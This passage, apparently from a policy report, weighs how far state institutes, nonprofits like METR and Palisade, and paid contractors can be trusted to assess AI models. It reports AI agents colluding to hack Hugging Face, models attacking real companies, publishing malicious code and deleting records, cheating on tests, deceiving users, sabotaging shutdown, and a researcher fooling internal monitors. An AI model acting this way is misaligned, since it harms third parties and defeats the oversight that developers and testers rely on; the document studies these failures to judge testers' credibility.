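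The range of tests is also limited. The published findings on Chinese models cover ability, cost, hijacking, safeguards and censorship, but not whether a model deceives its user. A programmer who switched to GLM-5.2 because an American model gave false reports about code could not learn from CAISI's assessment whether GLM-5.2 was any more honest.

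## How exposed is the UK institute to political and commercial pressure?

UK AISI regularly names American models and publishes unflattering results about them, which CAISI rarely does. But no law protects UK AISI's freedom to publish these results. Its ministers do business with the companies it tests, and those companies can refuse to give it their next model. Anthropic reportedly refused for the first time in September 2026.

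### A research team inside a ministry

The institute is a research organisation within the science department, according to the web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's letter to the prime minister. No Act of Parliament sets out its job or guarantees its independence, so ministers can rename it, move it or change its priorities without a vote. By contrast, the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's official economic forecasts, has discretion by law over how it works.

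Parliament's oversight is also fairly loose. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that the institute had taken until that week to confirm a meeting the committee requested in July. The summer break and the institute's accident in July may explain the delay.

The institute's lack of power to demand models has long been a concern. In May 2024 a Commons committee praised the institute's staff but expressed "major concern" that it could not access developers' future models, Research Professional News reported.

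For a while, ministers promised a law on the most powerful AI. In March 2025, Feryal Clark, then a minister in the science department, was asked about regulatory powers for the institute and said the government was clear in its "ambition to bring forward legislation" on such systems, according to Parallel Parliament. By July, she was answering a similar question without mentioning a law, saying instead that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament). Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records a minister still giving that answer in January 2026. Testing remained voluntary that September, so the promised law had evidently not arrived.

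Andy Burnham's government has talked more about rules, but mostly international ones. On 30 November 2026, Burnham proposed four principles for AI, including checks by independent experts who might work inside the companies. He presented them as the start of a conversation leading to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The government also planned to amend a cyber security bill to make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches, but the amendment would not give the institute access to any model.

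The EU's AI Office has legal powers that UK AISI lacks. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, explains that the office can demand documents and access to general-purpose models, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate them. The article adds that companies are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. UK AISI could also lose some of the companies' informal help if it gained such powers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder.

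### What the new name changed

When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In a letter to MPs, Peter Kyle kept weapons, cyber-attacks and serious crime at the centre of the institute's work.

Some critics saw a turn towards the military. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute took the UK institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, as a sign that Britain was turning its attention to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. RUSI later described the British and American renamings as part of a wider drift from "safety" towards "security".

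The new focus has not so far displaced the institute's work on misaligned behaviour. Less than a month after the renaming, the institute published its approach to both misuse and loss of control, according to the blog list on AISI's website. Its posts on misaligned behaviour became much more common in 2026. No post title or summary since the renaming mentions military use, although work for the armed forces would probably stay secret.

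The renaming's effect on the institute's work on bias is harder to judge, because the list doesn't mention bias before or after the change. The institute has kept studying some social effects of AI, including whether chatbots misinform voters.

The security focus may still have affected which kinds of misaligned behaviour the institute studies, since the cheating study, the GPT-6 Astra simulations and the July accident all came out of hacking tests.

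### Business with the companies it tests

The government has signed memoranda with three of the companies whose models the institute tests. In Anthropic's, announced on the same day as the institute's new name, the two sides agreed to explore how the company's models could improve public services. OpenAI's, from July 2025, covered possible investment in AI infrastructure and the use of AI in public services. Google DeepMind's broader partnership followed in December. The department that houses the institute was therefore hoping for investment or useful products from companies that a bad test result could embarrass.

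Developers also help fund the Alignment Project, a programme run by the institute that pays outside researchers to work on making AI systems behave as intended. By February 2026 it had £27 million and its first 60 projects, according to AISI. Anthropic was an early backer, and OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. This is a milder conflict of interest than a contractor has when developers pay its fees, because the grants go to outsiders and taxpayers fund the institute itself, so it could keep testing if a developer withdrew its money.

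The institute also does research with AI companies. In October 2025 it reported, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, that attackers may be able to corrupt a model through its training data more easily than previously thought. The finding did not make any developer look good. In May 2026 the institute announced that it would work with Microsoft on testing safeguards and dangerous capabilities.

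The government is also becoming an investor in British AI firms. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that it would put £500 million directly into them, according to Westminster Brief. This matters little for now, because UK AISI's published results are mostly about American models, but it would matter more if the institute had to test a model from a company in which the government held shares.

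The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced on 23 September that Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, would become its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Advising on security fits better with testing than her earlier role, which included helping the country benefit from AI. However, she still works for both the institute and the government that receives its test results.

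All these ties are public, and no evidence has emerged that any of them changed a published result. Such evidence might be a draft with a damaging figure that was cut before publication, or a former employee's account of ministers delaying a report. The lack of such evidence is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders rarely see drafts.

### A prime minister who wants warnings

Political pressure can also push a tester towards alarm. In September 2026 Burnham said he would put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to him that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and he quoted the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. The institute also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for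 global action* (2026).

The directors may well be right, and they said they "remain highly uncertain". But their letter was useful to a prime minister who wanted an international agreement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published the same day, called on nations to unite behind human control of AI. Some people distrust nonprofits because they have a cause, and the institute's political superiors have now adopted a similar one.

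This is a better reason to be cautious about the letter than about the institute's test reports, because the letter gives the directors' judgement about the future, while the reports record the number of runs and what the model did in them.

### The model that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, with relaxed safeguards and only for approved partners. ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had declined to give the model to UK AISI for testing before release, although similar American organisations had received it. It was the first Anthropic model that the institute had not tested before release. The same week, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the institute had tested in advance.

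British officials privately worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears that only the US government would get to review the strongest models. In public, the Cabinet Office said the institute was still collaborating closely with Anthropic.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had reportedly helped stop CAISI's public reports in June. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on 25 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*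 (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request covered the models the two companies had launched on 22 September, including Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Neither company confirmed this.

### Why Mythos 5.1 and not GPT-6 Astra?

American pressure is the best-supported explanation. Anthropic announced that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government to expand access" to more partners, including international ones. The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle.

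The official account does not explain the case of GPT-6 Astra, however. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", which should have included Astra. American agencies may have finished testing Astra sooner, or the policy may have been newer or looser than the official suggested. Butcher (2026) says in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Politico described a request, and it is unclear whether the company had received it by 1 September.

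Anthropic also had reasons to hold back without being asked. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had ordered it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though the government later lifted those controls. RUSI argued at the time that a company the government had just labelled a supply chain risk had little leverage to refuse a voluntary request. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers. Anthropic, however, had been punished more publicly.

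The limited release of Mythos 5.1 could have contributed to the refusal, but it is not enough to explain it. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations, whereas Astra was for the public. However, Anthropic had also restricted the first Mythos model, and the institute had tested that one.

Anthropic most likely held the model back with Washington's wishes in mind, whether or not it had received a specific request. The launch came four weeks after the institute's report on Mythos 5's attack on real people, but no evidence suggests that Anthropic was retaliating. It continued to work with the institute on the investigation, and the White House's request covered OpenAI too.

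### Did the institute get its access back?

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher writes that the change restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The next day Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models. But when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

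The institute eventually got Mythos 5.1. Its 23 October paper on the July attack includes results for that model, which Anthropic wasn't selling to the public. On 1 December it published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither publication proves that the institute had the model it tested before release, and it is unclear whether Anthropic has given the institute a new model in advance since the reversal.

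Parliament could require companies to submit models to the institute before selling them in Britain. Such a law might not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering that model only to American organisations.

### Does dependence make the institute gentler?

A tester that can be refused the next model has a reason to go easy on the last one. Suppose that publishing a harsh report is worth v to the institute, early access to the developer's next model is worth A, and the report raises the chance of a refusal by Δp. On this simple account, publishing is worthwhile only if

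v > A × Δp

If early access is worth ten times as much to the institute as publishing one report, it does better to withhold the report when publishing would raise the chance of the developer refusing access by more than 10 percentage points. The institute can feel this pressure without any threat from the developer, as long as it believes the risk exists.

UK AISI needs nobody's permission to test a released model such as the programmers' coding assistant, but its report could still jeopardise its access to the next model before release. Ministers add to the pressure by treating such access as an achievement. In June 2026 one told the Lords that the institute was among "only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable before release. Losing access would therefore embarrass the government as well as hamper the testers.

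An institute that gave in to this pressure could leave out a model's name, delay publication until a newer model had replaced the one tested, or avoid running a test that might produce awkward results, but it probably wouldn't falsify a figure. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to detect that the institute had avoided a test.

The institute's record since April 2026 gives some idea of how strong the pressure is in practice.

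| Unwelcome finding | Published | What the developer did next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued another agent's sabotage in 7% of cases | April | Anthropic shared Fable 5 before its release in June |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs | July | OpenAI shared GPT-6 Astra before its release in September |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test | August | Anthropic did not share Mythos 5.1 before its launch |
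| GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets more often than earlier OpenAI models | September | The institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December |
| Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders in 60% of simulated challenges | October | Unclear |

American policy explains the one known refusal better than the finding does. The September case is the most impressive because the institute had a strong reason to avoid annoying OpenAI when it published its results on Astra, four days after Politico reported that Washington wanted the company to withhold new models. OpenAI had already disclosed much of the result in its system card, which lowered the risk, but the institute added the unfavourable comparison with older models.

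The table includes only what the institute published, so it can't show whether other findings were softened or dropped. For example, the institute has published no rate of misaligned behaviour for a Google model, and readers can't tell from the table whether one was left out. Still, the record is good evidence that the institute can embarrass Anthropic and OpenAI without automatically losing access.

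Developers have reasons to keep cooperating even after a harsh report. The institute finds flaws that they can fix before criminals exploit them, and in July 2026 it described attacking companies' internal monitors to look for weaknesses. A refusal also attracts bad publicity, as Anthropic's did in September.

None of this protects the institute from the White House, which gets no such benefit from British tests. If the American government was the obstacle to getting access to Mythos 5.1, going easy on Anthropic would not have helped. The greater temptation is for British ministers to avoid offending the American government, which could ask companies to withhold models again. Burnham plans to spend 2027 seeking common international rules for AI, while Trump has said he opposes robust regulation.

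## Are nonprofits and contractors more credible?

A nonprofit doesn't have to please a minister or promote an industry. But to test an unreleased model or see a company's internal records, it depends on the developer's consent as much as UK AISI does, and a contractor usually depends on the developer's money as well. Both have more freedom when the model is already on sale, so their credibility depends a good deal on the kind of work they are doing.

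### Who pays METR?

METR, which studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, is funded by donations. Its named donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR has taken no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, so it has no developer fees to lose when it publishes something a developer dislikes.

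The companies give METR a lot of free model use, which it relies on for evaluations, research and engineering. A developer that took offence could stop providing it, and METR would have to raise money to pay for it or do less work. This gives developers some leverage over METR, though less than if their fees paid its salaries.

Governments also support METR. It has a small contract with the EU's AI Office, and UK AISI is one of its donors. The UK AISI donation is awkward because METR is due to review that institute's July accident. METR's policy is to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest that it can't remove, so the review ought to mention the donation.

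METR's choice of models is less independent than its funding. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023. METR worked in partnership with the developer on 12 of them, all about OpenAI or Anthropic models. The three marked "no company involvement" are about the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, so programmers who want an unannounced check of an American coding assistant won't find one on the list. METR has a good reason to prefer partnership, which gives it earlier and deeper access.

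Readers also can't infer much from METR's silence about a model. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer METR is working with, and they use code names to discuss the work.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on whether AI agents inside AI companies might deliberately cause harm. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' written reasoning and see private information, such as how the companies used the models.

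METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, "but had no editorial control", according to METR's statement quoted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. For example, a company could stop METR from publishing a figure from its internal records, but it couldn't rewrite METR's conclusion. These are good terms for a tester, but METR might have to publish a conclusion without the best evidence for it, and readers would then have to trust METR.

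METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also reports that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

METR also concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job or appear to, a finding that bears directly on the programmers' complaint. It drew on system cards, incidents that companies had reported to it privately, and cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations, so the objection that models behave differently when they recognise a test matters less here than it does for UK AISI's sabotage studies. But these incidents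 include only what somebody noticed, and they don't show how often a model deceives an ordinary customer.

The companies had the right to withhold evidence, but METR still reported some unfavourable findings. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for some weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and that current models would find the same trick very hard. METR also had access to Google, which is missing from UK AISI's published rates of misaligned behaviour.

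### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate how the agents had behaved. The nonprofits' 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms in unusual detail:

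- OpenAI paid no fee but supplied free model use worth about $400,000, which is 4% of what Congress gives CAISI in a year.
- OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records that the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later.
- The investigators could address seven questions. How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope, and so was the quality of OpenAI's response.
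- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text.
- The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had withdrawn it from its own researchers too.

They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack.

Critics argued online that this report shouldn't be called independent, because OpenAI could remove anything it didn't like, refuse to invite the same people next time, or end their free access to its models. Some also objected that the team was tiny and the questions too narrow.

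Wijk and colleagues answer the concern about redactions fairly well. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked where they had done so.

The testers are also frank about the pressure on them. They write that METR's work depends on good relations with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They stand by their substantive claims but say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. UK AISI faces the same pressure whenever it wants early access to the next model. The report's counts and descriptions are probably more trustworthy than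 its tone or its choice of what to emphasise.

The objection about scope is harder to answer. Between 13 and 19 July the agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems, and the investigators had no mandate to examine that breach. Readers can learn from a note about redactions what a company removed from an answer, but the note can't make up for a question the company ruled out at the start.

OpenAI widened the investigators' access when they asked. It had planned a two-day visit but ended up allowing six days over three visits. The investigators got about 285 records of agents' runs from the first two visits, and the third brought the total to about 1,300. The extra material led them to expand and revise the report significantly. For instance, they had thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages was a project stage, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

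The amount of material also made the review less competent, and a government tester would have had the same problem. Nobody could read 1,300 very long records in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the incident. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it didn't say clearly that an agent had disguised a malicious change to somebody's code. The investigators saw no sign that Sol lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

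### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its longest inside assessment of 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic again provided free model use and paid no fee.

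In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to the report's opening note, Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

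That reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how one laboratory doubled its pace would help its rivals. Outsiders still have little to check. They can examine the part based on test scores, which METR published. The growth rate there was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. For much of the rest, outsiders have only METR's judgement and a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

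METR was nonetheless free to contradict its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. The public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the company did exceed two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. The public statement wasn't false, but it sounded more certain than Anthropic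 was, and outsiders could learn this only because METR had read both versions.

METR had publicly disagreed with Anthropic before. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR wrote that the report's evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, and published its original review beside the updated one so that readers could see what had changed.

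A company's right to redact a review is less worrying than a right to veto it, even when the company redacts heavily and never uses the veto. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked the review completely. Anthropic made no redactions, and after its comments the authors changed only minor wording and improved part of their method. But if Anthropic had used the veto, the public might never have known that the review existed. In November Anthropic redacted far more, but METR could tell readers that it had.

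METR's clearest advantage over the state testers is that it publishes these terms. Outsiders know what Anthropic and OpenAI could do to METR's text, but not whether a developer can do the same to a report by CAISI or UK AISI.

### A tester that wants to persuade

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that is open about wanting to change minds, builds demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour to inform policymakers and the public about the risks, including losing control of AI.

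A sceptic could reasonably doubt a group like Palisade. It will look for situations where models misbehave, may try many wordings before one works, and has more to gain from publishing a striking result than a dull one. It can also describe the result in the most alarming terms the facts allow. Even if its staff did all of this sincerely, the public would end up with an exaggerated idea of how models usually behave.

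A group's motives arguably matter much less once its evidence is public. If it releases its prompts, code and full transcripts, a reader who distrusts it can rerun the test and change whatever looks rigged.

Palisade's best-known experiment is an example of this. In 2025, Palisade gave models simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. Readers could easily conclude that the model was trying to preserve itself.

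Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, then ran Palisade's set-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini also resisted shutdown, but its reasoning suggested that it was prioritising finishing the problems. When they added a clear instruction that complying with the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared in Gemini and in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Their recheck confirmed the behaviour but weakened the most frightening explanation for it, self-preservation.

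Palisade followed up with more than 100,000 runs on thirteen models. It agreed that the wording of the instructions made a large difference, but some models still interfered when explicitly told not to, up to 97% of the time. Ambiguous instructions therefore explain much of the original result, but probably not all of what Palisade later found.

The researchers who did the recheck also had an interest, because their employer makes Gemini. That hardly mattered, since anyone who suspected them of excusing their own product could repeat the recheck. But an outsider who doubts METR's November estimate can't repeat the analysis, because Anthropic holds the data. Readers may therefore have to take less on trust from a campaigning nonprofit that tests a released model in the open than from a more neutral one that reports on secret material.

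Publishing transcripts only partly answers the charge, because they show the runs that a group chose to release and not the situations it tried and dropped. If Palisade reported that a coding model lied about failed tests, the transcripts could prove that it did. But to estimate how often customers should expect such lies, a reader would also need to know how Palisade chose the tasks, and preferably see results on tasks that someone else chose.

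### Contractors

Apollo Research's *Our norms* describes how the contractor tries to limit the conflict of interest that comes with being paid by developers. Apollo generally asks for a fair market price. It refuses work where the payment depends on the outcome, and it takes no miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a client stay out of that client's evaluation.

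These rules stop a developer from paying for a particular result, but the developer can still hire a more lenient tester next time. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued complex bonds paid for the ratings and could go to another agency for a better one.

The contract determines who owns a tester's findings and who may publish them, and developers rarely publish their contracts with testers. In ordinary consulting, the client usually owns the report it paid for and decides who sees it. AI testing seems to work much the same way, since the public often learns of a contractor's findings from the developer's system card. To its credit, OpenAI printed Apollo's doubts about its own results on GPT-6 Astra, but readers still can't tell how much of Apollo's work a system card leaves out.

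A contractor may control little of the process once the developer has its tests, as Anthropic's recent accidents show. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents, and Anthropic disclosed that all four happened in hacking exercises built by the same evaluation partner. Anthropic regularly ran these exercises before releasing a model. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access and didn't specify which systems were in scope, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

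In one exercise, Mythos 5 published malicious code on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password or key that the model used to get into a real security company's database. In another, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records.

The exercises therefore count against the competence of both the partner and Anthropic, which ran them for months without noticing the open connection. To its credit, Anthropic calls the models' behaviour misaligned rather than blaming only the set-up, and admits that its checks before release gave no warning of anything so severe.

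Anthropic, not the partner, searched the records, notified the people affected and told the public. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the records that led to the fourth, from January, while gathering material for METR's investigation. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. METR's involvement improved the public record before METR published anything about these incidents, because someone outside the company was going to look at the files.

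Anthropic has since set requirements outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Such rules are overdue for every kind of tester, since UK AISI made a similar mistake with open internet access. METR's record is better so far, but not perfect. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An initial scan of METR's evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders.

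### Rules for outside auditors

Evaluators and developers have both started writing down what independence requires. According to METR's *Careers* page, METR has contributed to two standards, STREAM and AEF-1. STREAM covers what a published evaluation should disclose, and AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside testers, including on independence and access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that evaluators should have expertise in testing frontier models, hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

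Anthropic named METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR easily meets the financial test, but it relies on free model use, so it is less clear whether it meets the operational test. Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers, so Accenture earns money when Claude succeeds. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a reason not to alarm the buyers of the services it sells that are built on Claude.

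On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The commitment carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact the companies signed with President Trump in September.

The companies are supposed to have their auditors by the end of December, but minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. An auditor who starts on time will have no agreed list of controls to check for the first month. The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor. METR refuses payment for this kind of work, so it could take part only if the pledge also covers unpaid evaluators. Anthropic's description of the accord as a promise to "partner with" auditors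 or evaluators suggests that it does.

Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and investors still find the audits useful. But these auditors follow detailed accounting standards, regulators can punish them, and courts can hold them liable for negligence. AI auditors have nothing comparable yet, so the choice of auditor matters more.

A more basic objection is that there may be little to audit against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Cotra works at METR and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, but wrote in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that companies don't make standard safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Cotra would rather see the evidence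 made public, because researchers can't develop good standards from opaque judgement. Six weeks after the essay, Anthropic's redactions forced METR to rely on opaque judgement in much of its November assessment.

Cotra's warning applies more to large questions about control than to complaints about released products. An ordinary audit would suit the programmers' complaint well if the auditor had a written rule for what counts as a false report and could publish the rate of false reports.

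METR has also called for deeper investigation of particular accidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log misbehaviour systematically and to examine the worst cases for the model's underlying motives and how they arose from training. Ideally, outsiders would do this or at least review it. METR made the proposal in late July, at about the time its staff first went to OpenAI under terms that excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. Few developers are likely to open that subject to outsiders voluntarily, since it involves their most valuable trade secrets.

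The pledge would be more valuable if every auditor had the right that METR won from Anthropic, to say when the company has removed something and whether the conclusions depended on it. A developer can grant this right without revealing trade secrets, and it would let customers distinguish an auditor who found no problems from one who wasn't free to report them.

The table compares the five kinds of tester on reports of misaligned behaviour in released models, which is the work that matters to the programmers. The state testers would compare more favourably on weapons or hacking.

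| Tester | Competence | Access | Independence | Freedom to publish | Checkability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | High: large technical staff and a record of finding real faults | Deep but revocable: developers share private material by choice | Mixed: taxpayers fund it, but ministers court the companies | Fairly good: it names models, but publishes selectively | Partial: it gives rates and methods, but keeps many tasks private |
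| CAISI | High but thin: skilled staff on a small budget | Deep: developers often supply models with fewer safeguards | Weak: it must promote American technology, and its staff informally report to the White House | Weak: officials reportedly halted its reports in June 2026 | Fair: its 2025 cheating study used mostly public tasks |
| METR | High: it specialises in agents, though large incidents stretch it | Deep when invited: it spent eleven weeks at Anthropic | Good: it takes no developer money, but needs free model use and goodwill | Good on conclusions: developers can remove evidence, and it says when they do | Mixed: outsiders can't see some of its best evidence |
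| Mission-driven nonprofit, such as Palisade | Varies: it is good at demonstrations, less so at measuring how common a fault is | Shallow but sufficient: it can use the public product | Mixed: it sells no product, but has a cause to advance | High: it needs nobody's consent | High if it releases prompts, code and transcripts |
| Paid contractor | Varies: Apollo is expert, but another firm's exercises let models reach real systems | Often deep: the client wants problems found before release | Weak: it hopes for the next contract | Weak: the client usually decides | Low: the client usually keeps the full records |
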